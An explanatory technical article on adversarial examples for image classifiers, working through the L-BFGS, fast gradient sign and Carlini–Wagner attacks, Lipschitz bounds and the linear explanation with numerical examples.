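# The L-BFGS and fast gradient sign attacks, and how far linearity explains adversarial examples

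## Classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "school bus". In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, someone adds a pattern too faint to notice, and the network then labels it an ostrich. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named these inputs and found them with the L-BFGS attack, which searches for the nearest image that gets a chosen wrong label. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs far less computation because it takes a single step along the sign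 of a gradient. The paper also proposed the linear explanation, that networks make these errors because they respond almost linearly to inputs with very many dimensions.

### From pixels to a loss

An image enters a network as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector $x$ of 784 values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. Three collections of images recur in the experiments:

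- MNIST holds handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training; each has 28 × 28 = 784 input values.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets out; each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its yearly contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take a colour crop of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values.

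AlexNet, the network that made ImageNet famous, was a main target of the early attacks. It has 60 million adjustable parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper).

A network's last layer produces one score per class, $S_1,\dots,S_C$, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

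$$p_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An optimiser can therefore raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. To avoid this when generating pictures typical of a class, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the class's raw score instead.

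The loss $J$ measures how badly the output fits a given label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to that label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

### The gradient with respect to the image

Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss is small on average over the training images. To do this, the algorithm needs the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the first layer's weights. Carrying the chain rule one multiplication further, with the weights held fixed, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. These pixel rates make up the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$.

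Suppose a network with one hidden layer gives some class the score $S(x)=v^\top\max(0,Wx+b)$, where $x$ is the image and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $W^\top D v$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active hidden unit, meaning one whose input is positive, and a 0 for every other unit. A pixel's influence on the score is therefore the sum, over the active units, of the weight from the pixel to the unit times the weight from the unit to the score.

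For the cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the separate scores combine as

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla_x S_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the rest. If the first of the three classes above is the right one, the coefficients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. A small step up this gradient works against the correct class and in favour of its rivals, the likeliest rival most.

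Simonyan and colleagues used the score gradient to find objects in photographs. They expected the pixels with large gradient entries, where a small change moves the score most, to lie on the object. An attacker can use the same gradient to choose which pixels to change and in which direction.

### How large a change is, and what the tangent predicts

Call the change that someone adds to the image the perturbation, $r$. Its size depends on the choice of norm. Take an image with four pixels and $r=(0.1,\,-0.2,\,0,\,0.2)$:

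- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.5;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.01+0.04+0.04}=0.3$;
- the L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute entry, 0.2.

The three numbers are close together on four pixels but can be very far apart on real images. For example, a change of 0.1 to each of MNIST's 784 pixels has an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. The choice of norm also affects what a perturbed picture looks like. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on learning systems, note that limits on L2 or L∞ tend to produce a slight blur over the whole picture, while a limit on L1 gives a few strongly altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper. A perturbation budget, written ε, is a limit on the L∞ norm, so no input value may change by more than ε.

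The gradient gives a forecast of what a perturbation will do, the first-order or tangent approximation:

$$J(x+r)\approx J(x)+r^\top\nabla_x J(x)$$

Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image is $(1,\,-2,\,5,\,0.5)$. The forecast rise in the loss is then 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The third pixel has the steepest slope but contributes nothing, because $r$ doesn't change it. The forecast is guaranteed to be accurate only as the step size approaches zero, so experimenters have to measure its error at the size of a real perturbation for each network.

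### Four things that "linear" can mean

A *linear classifier* computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With only two classes this amounts to a list of weights $w$ and a threshold $T$, which is how Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define it: an email counts as spam if $w^\top x>T$. The gradient of the score is $w$ at every input, so the tangent is exact over any distance. (This is true of the scores. Softmax and the logarithm come afterwards, and they bend the loss even when the scores are perfectly straight.)

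Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,a)$ for an input $a$. Others use maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums; *Maxout Networks* (2013), with Goodfellow as first author, describes maxout as "locally linear almost everywhere". Networks of either kind are *piecewise linear*, meaning that input space divides into many patches and the network is exactly affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) on each. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected patch on which the network is affine. A single layer of 20 ReLUs with two inputs can divide the plane into as many as 211 regions, and a ReLU network with $N$ units in total can have at most $2^N$. In the one-hidden-layer formula above, the matrix $D$ is constant inside a region and changes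 at the border. So a network can be exactly linear around every image, yet its gradient can still change sharply within the distance of a perturbation if the regions are small enough.

A network can also be *close to its tangent throughout a neighbourhood*. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, put a number on this, the largest gap between the loss and its tangent that any perturbation within the budget can open up:

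$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left|J(x+r)-J(x)-r^\top\nabla_x J(x)\right|$$

A γ of 0.1 means that no permitted perturbation makes the forecast wrong by more than 0.1. Qin and colleagues search for the worst perturbation with 50 gradient steps, which may miss it, so the measured γ can be too low. A small γ does not require ReLUs. They trained networks to keep γ small using softplus units, $\log(1+e^a)$, a smooth version of the ReLU with no exactly straight piece.

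The weakest claim is that a network is *close to its tangent along one direction*. To test it, an experimenter fixes a direction $d$ and plots the scores at $x+td$ as the distance $t$ varies. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a maxout network and one handwritten 4, and the ten class scores were lines with a few bends. Such a plot covers only one line through a 784-dimensional space. For example, the function $f(u,v)=u+50v^2$ has the tangent $u$ at the origin. The tangent matches $f$ exactly at any distance along $u$, but a step of 0.1 along $v$ raises $f$ by 0.5, where the tangent predicts no change. Closeness along one direction therefore doesn't establish closeness throughout a neighbourhood, which requires closeness along every direction inside it.

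### From spam filters to photographs

Spammers were fooling classifiers long before anyone tried it on deep networks. They added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formulated this practice as an optimisation problem. The target was naive Bayes, a filter that adds up one contribution per feature of an email, each reflecting how much more likely that feature is in spam than in honest mail. Each change to a feature carries a penalty, and the spammer must find the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the filter's sum below the threshold. The solution is the email nearest to the original, measured by total penalty, that the filter lets through. Szegedy and colleagues posed almost the same problem nine years later, with images in place of emails and Euclidean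 length in place of the penalty.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer who knows all of the filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek's attacker can only submit messages and see how the filter labels them, which is enough to evade a linear classifier with continuous features. The attacker estimates the weights by varying one feature at a time near the threshold, then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to the penalty for changing it.

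Spam specialists knew well before 2010 that linear classifiers are easy to evade, and some of them hoped that nonlinear ones would resist attack. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files, published in 2013, whose designers could get only 0.025% of their malicious files past a nonlinear version. The designers attributed this to the nonlinearity, but they had used an attack suited to linear classifiers.

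In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers using the gradient of the classifier's own score. They started from a malicious PDF, changed it in steps that lowered the score, and pulled the result back whenever the total change exceeded a limit. They tried this on neural networks and on support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place their boundary as far as they can from the nearest training examples. Adding five to ten keywords to each malicious file made a linear SVM miss almost all of them. Because a linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next keyword.

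Neural networks looked much harder to attack because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which made gradient descent stall. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again.

The same paper includes a small MNIST demonstration in which the classifier labels an altered "3" as a "7", even though the image only weakly resembles a 7. The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about twenty pixels from black to white. Biggio and Roli later counted this among the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learners, but the digit classifier in the 2013 paper was a linear SVM.

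By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy and colleagues, who published in December 2013, wanted to see what a deep network had learned and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign an image to another class, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes were almost invisible. They found one for every image they tried, on MNIST networks, on AlexNet and on a large network trained on YouTube frames, and some of the altered images also fooled networks they had not been made for. FGSM and the linear explanation followed in December 2014.

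The finding was hard to reconcile with what else people knew about these networks. One of the MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 200 units, mislabelled only 1.54% of the test digits. It made no errors on training digits after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel was added, but it mislabelled all of them after chosen perturbations with a smaller root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel. Slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, record the group's puzzlement. The networks were not obviously overfitting, since they did well on images held back from training. One member of the group wondered whether high dimension alone might be the cause. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points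 may lie close to some decision boundary.

A classifier can get nearly every new image right and still fail at points close to almost every one of them. Test accuracy is an average over images that turn up, so it doesn't limit errors at points that never do. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the misclassified points might be scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet close to everything. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such points occur. This leaves open why an accurate classifier would have errors so close to almost every image.

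## The L-BFGS attack: searching for the nearest misclassified image

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for the image nearest to $x$ with a chosen wrong label $l$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ returns a label and $m$ is the number of input values. The second condition, called the box constraint, keeps every value of $x+r$ between black and white, so that it is still an image.

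A gradient-based optimiser can't use the condition $f(x+r)=l$ directly, because a label jumps from one class to the next and has no slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for the wanted label:

$$\min_r\ c\,|r|+J(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The constant $c$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the length of $r$. If $c$ is large, the best $r$ is short and the image keeps its old label, while a small $c$ lets $r$ grow long enough to make the network confident in $l$. The attack runs the optimiser for several values of $c$ and keeps the shortest perturbation that produces the label $l$. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can repeat the search for each one and take the shortest result.

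### How L-BFGS chooses a step

The gradient gives an optimiser the downhill direction but not the distance to move. Estimating the distance requires the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose a function of one variable has slope −4, and after a step of 0.5 the slope is −1. The slope is rising by 6 per unit, so the function should level out about 0.17 further on.

With $m$ variables, the curvature is an $m\times m$ matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a photograph. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network that takes 146,523 input values. The Hessian for that many inputs would have more than 21 billion entries.

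L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) estimates the curvature from steps it has already taken. After each step it stores the change in position, $s_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$, and the change in gradient, $y_k=g_{k+1}-g_k$. For a quadratic function, the Hessian times $s_k$ is exactly $y_k$, so each pair measures the curvature along the direction just travelled. The method keeps only the latest few pairs, combines them into an approximate inverse Hessian $H_k$, and moves along $d_k=-H_kg_k$. As *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes, L-BFGS tries the full step first. It accepts a step length once the function has fallen far enough and the slope along $d_k$ has flattened enough. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which is about 4.4 million numbers instead of the 21 billion in a full matrix, and allowed up to 150 steps for each value of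 the constant.

The attack uses a variant, L-BFGS-B, that respects upper and lower bounds on each variable. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, describe one round of it:

1. Build a quadratic model of the function from the current gradient and the stored pairs.
2. Follow the downhill direction. When a variable reaches its bound, hold it there and let the others continue, so that the path bends along the walls of the box.
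3. Stop at the first low point of the model on this path, and fix the variables that are at a bound there.
4. Minimise the model over the remaining variables, and cut the move short if it would leave the box.
5. Search along the line from the old point to the new one for a step that lowers the real function.

The method needs positive curvature estimates to guarantee a downhill search direction. Byrd and colleagues therefore discard a pair if the slope did not rise along the step, as can easily happen with a neural network's loss.

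### A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose a classifier has two classes and 100 inputs, all equal to 0.5. It chooses class A when the score $w^\top x+b$ is positive and class B otherwise. Here the score is 2. Ten of the weights have size 0.3 and ninety have size 1/30, so the L2 norm of $w$ is $\sqrt{0.9+0.1}=1$ and its L1 norm is $3+3=6$.

Without the box constraint, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction opposite the weight vector. Moving one unit in that direction lowers the score by 1, so the boundary is 2 units away. The ten inputs with large weights must each change by 0.6, and the other ninety by 0.067.

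The box constraint rules this out, because an input at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5. At that limit, the ten large-weight inputs lower the score by $10\times0.3\times0.5=1.5$. The other ninety must lower it by the remaining 0.5, so each must change by 0.167. The distance becomes $\sqrt{10\times0.25+90\times0.0278}=\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

Now solve the penalised problem without the box, using the cross-entropy loss for class B. With two classes this is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{s})$ for a score $s$. A move of length $t$ against the weights brings the score to $2-t$, so the optimiser minimises $ct+\ln(1+e^{2-t})$. For $c$ below 0.88 the minimum lies at

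$$t=2+\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$$

and for higher $c$ the best move is none at all.

| $c$ | Length of the best perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.60 | class B |
| 0.1 | 4.20 | class B |
| 0.3 | 2.85 | class B |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | on the boundary |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | still class A |
| 0.9 | 0 | still class A |

The attack works for every $c$ up to 0.5, and the largest $c$ that works gives the closest example. With the box constraint, the largest working value drops to about 0.22, and the minimiser at that value is the point at distance 2.24 found by hand.

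The penalised method finds the exact answer here because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so the optimiser can't get stuck at a worse one. The minimiser moves continuously as $c$ falls, so some value of $c$ puts it exactly on the boundary. No shorter perturbation can reach the boundary, because it would have the same loss and a smaller distance penalty, giving a total below the minimum.

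Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact for convex losses. This is true for two classes but only approximately so for more, even when the classifier is linear. With two classes, the target's probability is 0.5 everywhere on the boundary, so the loss is constant along it. With three, the target can be the most probable class at just over a third if the other two are equally probable, or may need nearly a half if one of them is much more probable than the other. The loss then varies along the boundary, and a search guided by the loss can miss the boundary's nearest point.

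Fixing the target label removes one difficulty. Tabacof and Valle point out that searching for any wrong label is a non-convex problem even for a linear classifier. The images that keep the original label form a convex region, and the attacker has to find an image outside it, so a straight line between two successful images may pass through images that fail. With a single target label, the attacker is searching for images that a linear classifier assigns to that label, and these form a convex region.

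A deep network's loss is not a convex function of the image, so L-BFGS may stop at a local minimum, and the minimiser may jump as $c$ changes. The length of the perturbation the attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Which way to search over c

Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for "the minimum $c>0$" at which the attack succeeds, where $c$ multiplies the distance. The worked example shows that this is backwards, because every positive $c$ below 0.5 succeeds and a smaller $c$ gives a longer perturbation. The mistake is probably only in the wording, since a search that drove $c$ towards zero would have produced much larger perturbations than those in the paper.

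Later accounts differ in how they treat the sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the goal as finding the $c$ that gives the smallest distance, and the attack software *Foolbox* (2017) also searches for the smallest perturbation. Two surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), mention a search over $c$ without giving its direction.

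Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, keep $c$ as the weight on the distance but describe raising it until the attack succeeds. In the worked example, a search that starts with $c$ below 0.5 succeeds at once with a needlessly long perturbation, and one that starts above 0.5 never succeeds. They add an optional bisection afterwards, but it can't help a search that has already moved $c$ in the wrong direction.

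Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by the constant, so they look for the lowest value at which the attack succeeds. They start from a tiny constant and double it until the attack succeeds, then bisect between zero and that value. Each new run starts from the perturbation the last one found, which saves steps.

The accounts also differ in whether they square the distance. Squaring it changes the critical constant in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.125 but does not change the nearest point.

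### How small the perturbations are

Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for 64 randomly chosen AlexNet images. In their MNIST experiments, they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per input value on a scale from 0 to 1. By that definition, 0.0065 is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. They magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. Tabacof and Valle found similar distortion with OverFeat. Across 125 adversarial images, the pixel changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 grey levels.

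For MNIST, the paper gives the average distortion that brought each classifier's accuracy on the training digits down to zero:

| Classifier | Error on test digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
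| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax layer | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. A sigmoid unit maps its input smoothly to the range from 0 to 1. An autoencoder learns features by reconstructing its input.

Fooling the weakly regularised linear classifier took a distortion of 0.062, between the values for the two sigmoid networks. So on MNIST, a classifier with no hidden layers was about as easy to fool as a nonlinear network. Nearby adversarial examples therefore don't require the complicated decision boundaries that a deep network can produce.

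Stronger weight decay more than doubled the distortion, but the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. Smaller weights alone can't explain the increase in distortion. Halving all the weights and the constant in the worked example would reduce the score to 1 and the norm of $w$ to 0.5, but the boundary would still be at distance 2. To move a linear boundary away from the data, weight decay must change the proportions between the weights or between the weights and the constants.

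A distortion of 0.058 over MNIST's 784 input values is an L2 norm of 1.6. If AlexNet's distortion of 0.0065 is spread over 150,528 values, the L2 norm is about 2.5. AlexNet's perturbations would then be longer than MNIST's, although each input value changed about nine times less.

Some of the altered digits even fooled networks trained on different digits.

### Layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds

To see how such small changes could reach the output, Szegedy and colleagues measured how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. A layer $\phi_k$ has an upper Lipschitz bound $L_k$ if

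$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\|\le L_k\|r\|$$

for every $x$ and $r$. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant and applies ReLUs. The most that $W$ can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value. The constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so that singular value can serve as $L_k$. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, doesn't enlarge differences either. The product of all the $L_k$ is then a bound for the whole network.

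The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, not including the factor for the network's contrast-normalisation steps.

A small bound would be useful because it would guarantee that no adversarial example exists within some distance. In the worked example, the bound on the score is the norm of $w$, which is 1. A score of 2 therefore can't reach zero within a distance of less than 2, and this guarantee is exact. For AlexNet, the guarantee is nearly useless. If the top score leads the next by 10, a bound of 793,000 excludes only perturbations with an L2 norm below about 0.00001, while the attack's perturbations had a norm of roughly 2.5.

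Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, and they suggest penalising the bounds during training. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* objects that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, whereas adversarial examples concern the network's behaviour near particular images.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such bound for a neural network and explain why it is so high. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions, each activation layer between two weight matrices makes the product too large by a factor of about $\pi$, so with five weight matrices it is nearly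 100 times too large.

Scaman and Virmaux checked this on networks with two inputs, small enough to search on a fine grid. For a ten-layer network, the product was 19,248, while the steepest slope on the grid was 17. Computing the true constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an efficient method for large networks is unlikely to exist. For AlexNet, with a different set of trained weights, they got a product of 36 million, which a refined method reduced to about 5.5 million.

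The steepest slopes researchers can find in a network are much steeper than those measured on ordinary images. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) measured the ratio of the squared size of output changes to the squared size of input changes for AlexNet's convolutional layers. The largest local ratio they found numerically was around 1, about a thousand times below their theoretical bound. Across ImageNet images, the ratio was around a thousandth.

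Bounds that hold only near a given image are tighter. A ReLU that outputs zero throughout a neighbourhood of the image can't pass on any change, so the calculation can leave it out. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) used this idea to obtain what were then the largest guaranteed minimum perturbations for AlexNet and for VGG-16, another large image network.

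### The pockets guess

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

The noise tests are consistent with this. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel is about five times as large as the chosen perturbations, but it made the two sigmoid networks mislabel only 5% and 4.3% of digits. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but 51% of the labels were still right.

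However, a flat boundary would produce the same result. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per input has a typical length of 2, the same as the distance to the boundary. But it changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.2, because most of the small changes cancel. Noise would have to lower the score by ten standard deviations to reach the boundary, which almost never happens, even though everything on the far side belongs to the other class. The failure of noise shows that the dangerous directions are rare, but it gives little evidence about the size of the region they lead to. When Tabacof and Valle later added noise to adversarial images, many kept their wrong labels.

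The comparison with the rationals can't be literally true either. Every interval of the real line contains rationals, but a correctly classified image has a small ball around it that contains no errors. This is because a network's scores vary continuously with the image, so a class that scores strictly highest at one image also scores highest at every image close enough to it.

If the errors do lie in pockets that ordinary data miss, a network could be trained on examples from them. Szegedy and colleagues likened this to hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers collect the examples a model gets wrong and train it on them again. They trained a network with two layers of 100 units on a mixture of digits and adversarial examples, replacing the adversarial examples with new ones throughout training. Its test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight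 decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. The Carnegie Mellon notes raise the possibility that such training just moves the adversarial examples somewhere else.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner set out to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They kept the exact problem of Szegedy and colleagues but changed the penalised version. For a target class $t$ and a perturbation $\delta$, their L2 attack minimises

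$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}S_i(x')-S_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

where $S_i$ is the raw score of class $i$. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must be, and is normally zero. The function $g$ is then the target's deficit against its strongest rival, and it becomes zero as soon as the target draws level.

This removes the mismatch between loss and boundary, because $g$ reaches zero exactly at the edge of the target's region, however many classes there are. Moving further into the region doesn't lower $g$. In the worked example without the box, the new objective puts the minimiser exactly on the boundary for every $c$ of 4 or more, whereas the logistic loss did so for only one value of $c$.

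On real networks a large $c$ still does harm. The optimiser moves in whichever direction lowers $g$ fastest, with little regard to distance, so it ends up at a worse local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works, rather than the largest, because $c$ now multiplies the misclassification term. They use 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. In 70% of cases, the perturbation at the smallest working $c$ was within 5% of the best they could get from any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

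They handled the box by a change of variables:

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$$

The right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, so an optimiser without built-in support for bounds can search over $w$ freely. They use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, they can also start from several random points near the image. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it with a small search.

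Carlini and Wagner chose $g$ after comparing seven objectives on MNIST. With random target labels and the change of variables, $g$ and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the perturbations found with cross-entropy were larger, with an average L2 norm of 4.35 compared with 3.47 for $g$. Three objectives based on the probabilities worked for only 44% to 55% of images.

Their explanation is that the target's probability is nearly flat around the original image, so the constant has to be enormous to start the search moving, and it is then about a million times too large near the boundary. They extend this argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well because taking the logarithm cancels the flatness. When the target's probability is near zero, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is close to the gradient of the original class's score minus the gradient of the target's score, and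 this difference need not be small.

Cross-entropy fails outright on distilled networks for a numerical reason. Defensive distillation divides the scores by a large number, called the temperature, during training but not afterwards. At a temperature of 100, the network learns to produce scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. The softmax then gives the winning class a probability so close to 1 that the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient also becomes zero, so L-BFGS stops where it started. When Carlini and Wagner gave L-BFGS an objective built on the raw scores, it worked again. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had only kept L-BFGS from finding them with cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every distilled network they tried, with perturbations only somewhat larger than on the undefended MNIST network.

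Carlini and Wagner's comparison tables contain no results for the original L-BFGS attack. The closest substitute is DeepFool, which repeatedly jumps to the nearest boundary of a linearised version of the network. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool's perturbations are slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS. When any wrong label would do, the perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 norm of 1.36 on MNIST against DeepFool's 2.11, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on the ImageNet network Inception v3. Their attack probably improved on L-BFGS by a similar margin, but confirming this would take a direct comparison on the same networks.

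Even the improved search doesn't always find the nearest example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far off it was using Reluplex, a program that can prove no adversarial example exists within a given distance. This problem is NP-complete, so they used a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units. They tried nine wrong labels for each of ten digits, and Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those 38, the Carlini–Wagner attack found examples at an average L∞ distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038.

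In many cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues found that the largest gaps arose because the attack's first few steps led away from the nearest example and into a worse local minimum. Starting from random points helped little. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the nearest example, gradient descent reached it.

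## The fast gradient sign method: one step within a fixed budget

The L-BFGS attack fixes a wrong label and searches for the smallest change that produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed the size of the change and looked for the one that raises the loss most:

$$\max_r\ J(x+r,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. Solving this exactly for a deep network would again take a long search. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the search by replacing the loss with its tangent at $x$. Writing $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, the problem becomes

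$$\max_r\ J(x)+\sum_i r_i g_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad|r_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

This problem is easy because each input value contributes its own term to the sum and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose every $r_i$ separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $r_i=\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is $r_i=-\epsilon$. All these choices together make up the fast gradient sign method:

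$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Each input value then adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the predicted rise in the loss, which totals $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient.

The four-pixel image from the first section had the gradient $(1,-2,5,0.5)$. With a budget of 0.2, the FGSM step is $(0.2,-0.2,0.2,0.2)$ and the predicted rise in the loss is $0.2\times8.5=1.7$. The perturbation in that section, $(0.1,-0.2,0,0.2)$, has the same L∞ norm, but its predicted rise was only 0.6. FGSM changes the fourth pixel by as much as the third, although the loss is ten times less sensitive to it. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

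### The step under other norms

An L2 limit makes the pixels compete for a shared allowance. The forecast $r^\top g$ equals the length of $r$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best step of a given length points straight along the gradient:

$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad\text{predicted rise }\ \epsilon\|g\|_2$$

Under an L1 limit, the best step uses the whole budget on the one pixel with the steepest slope. The table gives the best step for the four-pixel image under each norm. To make the rows comparable, each budget equals the size of the FGSM step in that norm.

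| Norm | Budget | Best step | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.7 |
| L2 | 0.4 | (0.07, −0.15, 0.36, 0.04) | 2.2 |
| L1 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 4.0 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives all three cases from Hölder's inequality. Whichever norm is used to limit the perturbation, the largest predicted rise is the budget times the gradient's size in the *dual* norm. The L∞ and L1 norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

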